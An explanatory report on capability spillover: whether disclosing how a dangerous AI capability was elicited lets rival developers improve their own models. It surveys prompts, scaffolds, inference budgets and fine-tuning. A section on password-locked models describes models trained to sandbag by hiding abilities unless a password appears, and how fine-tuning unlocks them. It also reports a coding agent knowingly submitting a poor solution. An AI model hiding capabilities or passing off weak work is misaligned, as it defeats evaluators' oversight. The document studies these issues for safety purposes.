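# Capability spillover when rival AI developers learn how a dangerous capability was elicited

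## What a dangerous-capability finding contains and who may be told

Capability spillover is an increase in one AI developer's capabilities that comes from learning about another developer's safety finding. It can happen when a company discovers that its new model can do something dangerous and warns its competitors. To find the ability, the company had to work out how to elicit it, and the warning may reveal the method. A competitor may then use that method to build a stronger model.

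The companies in this position are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or beats the average capability of the best existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Lawmakers have preferred a measurable criterion. In 2024 the American and European rules both started from the computing used in training, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 arithmetic operations respectively, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American system of reporting dangerous findings. The proposal describes compute as only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It predicted that most early reports would come from five to ten companies.

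A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would cause serious harm if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's wishes. Shevlane and colleagues list attacking computer systems, helping with weapons, manipulating people and building further AI systems, among other capabilities. An evaluation may find no cause for alarm. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives chemistry and biology results for a model that writes code. Its evaluators used public and private question sets and found the model at or below the level of comparable open models. A threshold finding is a developer's or evaluator's conclusion that a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability that the developer's own safety framework, or a law, treats as dangerous. The usual responses are tighter security or a delayed release.

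### How evaluators bring a capability out

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "elicitation" to mean work done after training to unlock or enhance what a model can do.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model repairs bugs in ordinary software. In the simplest test, the evaluator pastes in the faulty code and asks once for a corrected version. With a better prompt, the evaluator asks the model to find the cause of the bug before writing the repair. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again, and that keeps notes when the task involves more text than the model can take in at once. The inference budget is the computing, time and number of attempts that the evaluator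 allows for each task; a model that fails on its first try at a bug may well succeed on one of the next nine. Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on a small set of chosen examples, such as past bugs with their repairs.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for active elicitation in its guidelines for evaluators. First, someone may steal the model, or its developer may release it openly, and whoever then holds it can fine-tune it at will. Second, even if nobody steals it, many users will try many approaches on a widely used model, and no one can predict how far clever prompting will take them. Third, the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

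All three stem from an asymmetry in what a test can prove. Success shows that a model can complete a task, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator prompted it badly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones, and they cite a hacking test on which a new scaffold raised the same model's score from 5% to 71%. Shevlane and colleagues give an older, less dangerous example: GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

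METR has evaluators practise on one set of tasks, fix what they can, and take the score on a second set. It sorts the failures they meet on the way into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works nearly everywhere. In the bug-repair test, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions by mistake, or the model might submit a repair without checking it although it had plenty of budget left.
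- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, say.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as telling the model to check every step, which can exhaust the budget before it finishes.

Evaluators correct spurious failures even during the final test, but leave any real failures they could not overcome in practice. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Telling the two kinds of failure apart takes judgement, and METR warns that the procedure can understate a model's ability if evaluators miss a fixable weakness, or overstate it if they treat a real failure as spurious. METR also suggests adding a safety margin to the measured result, because later improvements may unlock more capability.

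### Six levels of detail

Evaluators finish with much more information than a verdict. The information they could pass on falls into six levels. The table illustrates these with the harmless bug-repair test, using invented figures.

| Level | What the recipient learns | In the bug-repair test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That the developer found a capability | The model has reached a threshold |
| 2 | Its domain and severity | The skill is software repair, at the standard of an experienced engineer |
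| 3 | The tasks and the score | The model repaired 140 of 200 bugs from public projects |
| 4 | The test conditions and inference budget | It had a command line, no internet, two hours and ten attempts per bug |
| 5 | The method in outline | The prompt asked for a diagnosis first, the scaffold reran the program after each change, and the developer fine-tuned the model on past repairs |
| 6 | The files needed to repeat it | Prompts, scaffold code, fine-tuning data, the test items and the fine-tuned model |

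Strictly speaking, the inference budget is part of the elicitation method, but it sits at level 4 because a score means little without it. For example, 140 repairs with ten attempts at each is a weaker result than 140 with one attempt at each. Level 3 covers a description of the tasks, while the test items themselves belong to level 6. Shevlane and colleagues class evaluation datasets as hazardous in their own right, since anyone who has the items can fine-tune a model on them.

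Level 1 also gives a rival useful information, because a developer that learns only that a capability exists at least knows where to look. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

Developers already publish some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their leading models of late 2025. It measured the disclosures against the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, whose signatories are expected to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts in its hacking tests, between 10 and 50, and the length of its runs on machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic described token limits, tools and some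 features of its scaffolds. OpenAI reported twelve attempts per hacking challenge and said that it used scaffolds and custom training where relevant, but didn't specify which it used in each evaluation. The comparison found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. So three of the eight publish a fair amount of level 4 and pieces of level 5. A private warning between companies could arrive earlier, before the model's release, and might also include level 6 and the rest of level 5.

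### Who may be told, and why rivals

The parties who might be told of a finding need different amounts of detail. Outside evaluators often see nearly everything, and they may well be the ones who make the finding. Under the EU Code, they get deep access to the model and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Government agencies and the public are also potential audiences. California's SB 53 requires transparency reports for the public, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that a government office collect reports from whoever makes a finding and pass the important ones to "defenders", including the other advanced AI companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also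 have an agreement on sharing such information directly with each other.

Telling a competitor is unusual and needs a reason. The simplest is that the competitor's model may have the same capability without anyone there knowing. Frontier models have a lot in common, so one company's finding is evidence about the others' models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that governments could order tests of models with a similar training scale or similar enhancements after training, to see how widespread a capability is. A rival that had been warned could run those tests without waiting for a government order.

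A rival could also add safeguards, such as better protection against theft and limits on who may use the model, how often and for what. It may not need much detail to do this. If it learns that the danger is severe and involves, say, attacks on power grids, it can restrict that kind of use before reproducing any results. Level 2 provides much of the information needed, though a company that has to turn customers away will probably want to see a score as well.

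In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way for frontier developers to slow down or stop together. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports the company's reasoning that one developer pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, so a meaningful pause needs "multiple well-resourced labs". Anthropic was talking about AI systems that improve themselves, but the same reasoning applies to other thresholds. A rival cannot join a pause over a finding it doesn't know about, and it has good reason to ask for proof before giving up time and money on a competitor's word. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluation results can help developers coordinate such decisions because they give the parties the same concrete evidence to argue about.

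### The dilemma

The difficulty starts when the rival needs proof. If it has received levels 1 to 3, tests its own model and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model is safe or its elicitation was poor. The quickest way to find out is to repeat the original test with the original method. But if that method works, the rival now has a model with the dangerous capability and knows how to elicit it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others that a system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

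*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposes an American reporting system, runs into the same difficulty. It recommends that reports include a full account of the evaluations and their results but omit fine-tuning techniques and the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, so reports would cover roughly levels 1 to 4. It also advises agencies not to gather any insights about how to achieve a given capability. Yet it would have governments able to order tests of other models with similar enhancements, and it is hard to see how an agency could identify those models without knowing, at least in outline, what the enhancement was. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, researchers discover a biological capability "through creative use of scaffolding and fine-tuning". A report without the fine-tuning would omit one of the two techniques that led to the discovery.

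How much a rival could gain depends on the kind of obstacle the method overcame. By METR's definition, the fix for a spurious failure works on nearly all other tasks, so a rival that learned one from a report on hacking could use it to improve at everyday programming. But such fixes are easy to find, and a competent rival probably has most of them already. A way past a real limitation is scarcer and would be more useful to a rival that lacked it, but it may not help on other tasks. These are inferences from a classification that METR calls informed guesswork and had not tested when it published it. Shevlane and colleagues, writing about misuse, reach a similar conclusion and ask for particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to produce.

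### Three harms that are easy to confuse

People may object to sharing a finding because a rival could gain from it, criminals could misuse it, or a trade secret could be lost. Capability spillover refers only to the rival's gain. The same disclosure can cause all three harms, which is probably why discussions conflate them, but in practice one can occur without the others.

A prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse could be valuable to a criminal with an account on the public version. It gives a rival developer almost nothing, because developers can make "helpful-only" versions of their own models, with the refusals trained away. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported using such versions in their tests. Misuse can therefore be a serious worry even when there is almost no spillover. The reverse also happens. A scaffold that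 manages long programming jobs well might be of little help to a criminal who lacks the computing power to run it for long, but of great help to a company with a data centre.

Trade-secret protection concerns what the discloser loses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* excludes fine-tuning techniques from reports because they are commercially sensitive, and it would exempt any trade secret in a report from release under the Freedom of Information Act. A company can suffer this kind of loss without any rival's model improving, for instance when an early report reveals what its next product will do. Spillover can also occur when the company had no secret to lose. Suppose an outside evaluator builds its own scaffold, uses it to find a dangerous capability and publishes the code. The method never belonged to the developer of the tested model, but any rival that adopts the scaffold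 may still end up with a more capable system.

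## How much capability prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning add

A rival can gain from an elicitation method only if the method improves the model it was developed on. These improvements are hard to compare because researchers test their methods on different tasks. A gain of ten percentage points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller advance than the same gain on a test of general knowledge, and a competitor can't tell from either score how much work the method would save.

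### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a method gives. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a new prompt then raises its score from p to p*. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that reaches p* without the prompt. Then:

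CEG = C′ / C

Ideally both training runs are as efficient as possible, so that no cheaper run would have reached the same score.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020, provides a simple example. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion version did with none. OpenAI trained both on the same 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the tokens cancel out:

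CEG > (175 billion × 300 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 26

The result is a lower bound because the small model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version, so OpenAI would have needed an even larger model to match it without examples.

Often no such pair of models exists. In some of those cases, Davidson and colleagues assume that multiplying training compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. For example, a better way of training a "verifier", a model that grades solutions to maths problems, raised scores by about 8 points. About 200 times more training compute had raised scores on the same test by 20 points, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

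Davidson and colleagues took fourteen examples from published papers and estimated the gain from each and the compute it required, without running experiments of their own. Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and some were above 20. When a method needed fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table gives five of their estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
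|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
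| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on maths, about 5 on science | 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are probably biased upward, because Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate for each benchmark, and researchers who invent a method tend to publish the tests where it does best. The unit also becomes unreliable where extra training barely helps. Their straight-line calculation for one combination of fine-tuning and repeated sampling gives a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high. Even a sound estimate applies only to the test behind it, so a small model that matches one with 26 times its compute on SuperGLUE still performs like a small model on nearly everything else.

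The estimates also describe models from 2020 to 2023. Most of the newer results below compare one model's scores in two set-ups. Converting those scores into compute-equivalent gains requires knowing how scores rise with compute across that model's family.

### Prompts

A prompt changes only the text the model receives. Solved examples help because they show the model what kind of answer the task requires. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps because models do poorly on problems with several dependent steps when they must answer immediately. Writing the steps down lets them build each one on the last.

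The step-by-step estimate in the table comes from PaLM, a Google model family whose largest member had too little training for its size, which made it easy to outperform. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with better-trained models from another paper, seven of eight test sets gave gains between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave no usable figure because the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one. The new tasks were also less mathematical, which probably explains some of the drop from the PaLM estimate.

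Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step without being asked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason privately before they reply. A frontier rival would now learn nothing from a warning that revealed a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning.

More elaborate instructions can even lower a model's performance. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system to solve visual puzzles and found that prompts prescribing a fixed way of reasoning made the model's attempts more alike and lowered its score, so he used a few plain sentences instead. The format of the puzzle mattered more. Of nine ways to write a coloured grid as text, comma-separated values worked best, and a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%.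 A loss like this is close to what METR calls a spurious failure, and a competent developer would find the fix in an afternoon of testing.

### Scaffolds

A bare language model can only take in and return text, so it can't do many tasks without the tools and memory that a scaffold adds. Davidson and colleagues cite a scaffold called LATS, with which GPT-3.5 beat the much larger GPT-4 on short programming problems when GPT-4 had only a basic prompt. They give no compute-equivalent gain for longer tasks, because no amount of extra training gives a sensible comparison if a bare model can't attempt the task.

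#### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds, or harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model's best score on games that are not public was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

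The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation grows long, replaces older material with a summary ("compaction").

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
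|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

At equal effort, the gap between the two scaffolds ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 points at the low setting. The better scaffold also cost less at every setting. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in runs where both scaffolds solved the game.

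The 37-point gain doesn't measure the value of a secret, partly because OpenAI had already publicly described both settings in July 2026 and urged outside developers to turn them on. OpenAI explained that the official harness of the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

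Second, some of the gain comes from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so the Standard harness leaves out something that Astra was trained to use. A rival that copied the software would not get that training, and its own model might not benefit as much.

The model itself also accounts for much of the final score. With the same two settings, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, still some 60 points short of Astra. The comparison is rough because the games and software were not identical, but the settings alone clearly don't take a model to 99.9%. Press coverage mixed up the effects of the model and the settings. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch story set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had earned its score in the Standard harness. Astra scored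 62.7% in that harness.

One result points the other way. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands Agents' open-source scaffold, against an official 30.16%. If that holds up, a third party's general-purpose scaffold can help a model about as much as OpenAI's own features help Astra, and the training argument is much weaker. But the figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves little weight until someone else repeats the test.

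#### When an elaborate scaffold adds nothing

METR has looked for gains of this kind on longer tasks and mostly not found them. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR underrated models by running them in plain scaffolds, since companies had put so much work into better ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products.

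METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. To check whether any difference was due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of the data. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, almost an even split. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it looked slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

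The transcripts suggest that this is because Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex for users who check in as the work goes on, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In other runs, it used most of its limited queries on an automated script that did not print the answers.

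METR admits that its versions of the two products were rough and that small changes might help moderately. It also ran GPT-5 rather than the variant OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though it doubts the variant would have more than doubled the time horizon. Still, its earlier tests on other models also showed no major improvement. In a reply under the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR says it had previously tried other published scaffolds.

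Public leaderboards show much larger differences. In scores collected by Vaughan for *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 58.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks in Claude Code, 74.7% in a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in one called ForgeCode. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares a general scaffold with a specialised one in 36 pairs across five benchmarks. The specialised scaffold won 34 of them, most often by 20 to 50 points.

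These numbers conflict with METR's less than they seem to. METR found Claude Code no better than a basic loop, and Claude Code is also the weakest of Vaughan's three. Neither comparison included ForgeCode on METR's tasks. Leaderboard entries also aren't controlled experiments, because different teams submit them, possibly with different budgets, and a team can adjust its scaffold to a public benchmark until the score stops rising. A scaffold built for one benchmark should beat a general one there, but this is more useful to a team that wants a high score on that benchmark than to a rival that wants a better model.

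A scaffold seems to help most when the simpler setup lacks something the task requires. ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to remember what it has already worked out, and the Standard harness provides little support for this. METR's basic loop already gave the models most of what they needed, so extra scaffolding added little.

### Inference budget

More attempts raise the chance that at least one is right. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a 10% chance per try, a model has about a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten tries. Longer runs help in a similar way because they give the model time to detect a mistake and start again.

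Davidson and colleagues found that making more attempts per problem had a large effect in AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times more compute to train.

The formula is optimistic because attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and because somebody has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Land's puzzle system shows both problems. Land, an independent researcher with no special access to any model, bought answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and combined them. For a hard puzzle, the system produces 29 candidate solutions, some from a written version of the grid, some from a picture of it, and some from code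 that the model writes to transform it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates, with their reasoning, and choose the two final guesses that the benchmark allows.

In February 2026 ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for the system on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, at $38.99 per puzzle. It was the highest score on the leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model, scored 54.2% at $15.72. Land also compared the system with ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which supplied most of the candidates and scored 52.9% at $1.90. This comparison is a better measure of what the system adds, and it shows a gain of 20 points at about 20 times the cost.

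Most of that improvement probably came from the number and variety of attempts. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles. The judges picked the correct answer on seven grids where the most popular answers were wrong, and solved one more by combining parts of several failed attempts, so a simple vote over the same candidates would have solved about 120. On one of those seven grids, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and the judges picked the only correct one. But they overlooked correct candidates on 17 grids. On one puzzle, every model made the same mistaken assumption about a colour key, so further attempts would not have helped.

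These breakdowns come from a single run. Land did not repeatedly rebuild the system with parts removed, because each full run costs about $2,400. He tuned the system on the public puzzles, but its verified score, on puzzles he never saw, was only about three points lower. He expects its lead over single models to shrink, and writes that models released after he submitted it in December 2025 had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. A rival that copied such a system might gain some months before ordinary progress caught up.

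A larger budget does not always improve results. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. On ARC-AGI-3, going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 27 points in the Standard harness but by only 2 in the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve. Where a larger budget does help, a warning would reveal little that a rival couldn't guess. Everyone knows that more attempts raise scores, though companies differ in how many they can afford.

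### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by bringing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it a new one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, illustrate the distinction with prompts. A model that translates well when asked to act as a professional translator already knew the language, whereas one that translates well only with a French–English dictionary in the prompt got the skill from the prompt.

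To study the first case, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer as well as they could when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back in programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, multiple-choice questions and a toy task.

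On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of maths problem also restored performance on the others, and in many cases fine-tuning unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it received. They point out that a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude may therefore have missed some of what Claude 3 could do.

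The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. That recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in mathematics, where the weak answers were so bad that the model rarely produced a good one to learn from.

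A model deliberately trained to hide a capability may be easier to unlock than one that came to hide it naturally. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards, though the total was still small. Later work has tried harder locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses "circuit-broken" models as well as password-locked ones. Circuit-broken models are trained so that their internal workings, and not only their answers, differ with and without the password. The paper's method starts from supplying the opening of the model's reply, a simpler technique that partly recovers the hidden ability with no training.

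Elicitation has a limit, however. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws out a model's abilities without any human-labelled answers. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one, but the instructions were only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing. It could certainly have spotted the word "sun", but nothing in the task connected that word with quality, and only someone who knew the rule could have supplied it.

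This affects which part of a fine-tuning method would be worth having. If the model already has the ability and a few good examples will bring it out, a rival that knows what to look for can probably write its own examples, and the original training data adds little. If fine-tuning taught the model something new, the data may be the most valuable part. The scientific papers in Davidson and colleagues' table are an example of such data. Training on them took about a tenth as much compute as training the original model, and let an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 540-billion-parameter one at hard mathematics.

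The two cases are difficult to tell apart from the outside because both end with a higher score. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing them, with proofs and toy models. Until evaluators can apply something like it to a frontier model, the number of examples needed is a reasonable clue, since an ability that appears after one demonstration was almost certainly there before.

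## How much of that gain a rival developer would receive

A method that raises the score of one company's model by twenty points may raise a competitor's by two, or not at all. A rival gains only if the method works on its own model, which was trained differently and has different weaknesses. The rival also needs a good enough model and enough computing power to use the method, and it must not already have an equivalent.

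Researchers can test directly whether a method works elsewhere. They develop it on one model, apply it unchanged to others and compare the scores.

### Scaffolds on other models

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had GPT-5.4 improve its own scaffold, starting from one that could only run shell commands. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4 attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, a second copy worked out why attempts had failed, and a third edited the scaffold. They then froze the best version and gave it to models from three other developers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, developed a scaffold on GPT-5.3-Codex and moved it to six other models. Their scaffold stores past successes and failures and uses the most similar ones to adjust its settings for each new task.

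| Model | Score before | Score with the new scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lin and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 (source) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
| **Huang and colleagues** | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (source) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 |
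| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |

All nine recipients improved, and three improved more than the source model did. A developer therefore can't treat its own gain as the most a rival could get.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues tested on only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 percentage points, and they give no confidence intervals. Both teams were also testing their own inventions. Lin and colleagues tested the other models on the same 89 tasks they had used to develop the scaffold, so some of what transferred may have been knowledge of those tasks. On a separate set of 500 software repairs, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.2% to 75.6%. That small gain would matter much less to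 a rival trying to reproduce a threshold finding, which would be running the original tasks anyway, than to one hoping for a better model in general.

Lin and colleagues also added each part of the finished scaffold to the starting scaffold separately. The memory, which held a dozen lessons from earlier attempts, added 5.6 points. New tools added 3.3, and software that forces a last check before the model finishes added 2.2. The system prompt, 79 lines of standing advice, lowered the score by 2.3. They ran this test only on GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show which parts transfer best to other models. Tools probably transfer better than advice, because a tool does the same thing for any model that can call it.

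Other gains depend on a particular pairing of model and scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra's partly did on ARC-AGI-3. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model and a scaffold developed together. A version of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations solved 35.0% of software repair tasks in its own scaffold, but 24.7% in a minimal third-party one. It ended without submitting a repair 64 times in its own scaffold and 155 times in the other. A rival that received only the scaffold or only the model would probably miss part of the gain.

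Developers are working to make their models less dependent on any one scaffold. DeepSeek tested a recent model in six families of scaffold, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model's abilities carried over well. DeepSeek is describing its own product, but if the report is right, a scaffold built around a competitor's conventions is not much of an obstacle to DeepSeek.

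### Prompts on other models

Prompts transfer less reliably. Most of the experiments use optimised prompts, which a program has rewritten many times, keeping the wording that scores best on one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests 49 pairings of an optimised prompt with a model it wasn't optimised on, using 559 chess puzzles. Scores rose in 31 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In one pairing, a prompt optimised on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%.

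The results were worse on a language test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), where moving prompts among eleven models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. The paper's explanation is that an optimised prompt corrects the mistakes its source model tends to make, and other models make different ones. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually improved the results of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less than they improved DeepSeek-V3's, and in a few cases they made them worse.

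*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measures how much of the benefit remains when prompts meant to make one model's creative writing more varied are used on another model. A small Qwen model given prompts from two other models got about two-thirds of the diversity gain and about four-fifths of the novelty gain that it got from prompts optimised on itself.

Prompt length may explain some of the variation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing solved examples to the minimum that still worked on the source model, then tested them on five other models. The prompt from one Gemma model worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while the prompt from one Qwen model worked on none. Shorter prompts tended to transfer less well, probably because they rely on the source model to fill in what's missing, and other models fill it in differently.

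Many of these models are small, and none of the tasks is dangerous. The results suggest that a rival frontier developer would find someone else's prompt worth a few hours of testing, but would often be better off writing its own.

### Fine-tuning examples on other models

Fine-tuning examples can teach another developer's model both a skill and the habits of the scaffold that produced the examples. Many public training sets for software repair consist of runs recorded in one scaffold, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open models that other teams had fine-tuned to repair software, along with the original versions of those models, in OpenHands and three other scaffolds.

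One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B solved 52.6% of the problems in OpenHands, up from 29.0% before fine-tuning. In a scaffold called OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of the fine-tuned model's commands, the score fell from 18.4% to 8.4%. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to its training scaffold, mainly because the model learns that scaffold's way of planning.

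The paper's own figures also support a higher estimate of how much of the gain a rival would receive. The fine-tuned model beat its original in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and scaffold. The exception is the one with the unreadable commands, which a competent rival could fix with a short translation program. In a minimal scaffold with no planning stage, the same Qwen version scored 37.6% against the original's 8.0%, a bigger improvement than in OpenHands. So most of the skill carried over to other scaffolds, even where the total score fell.

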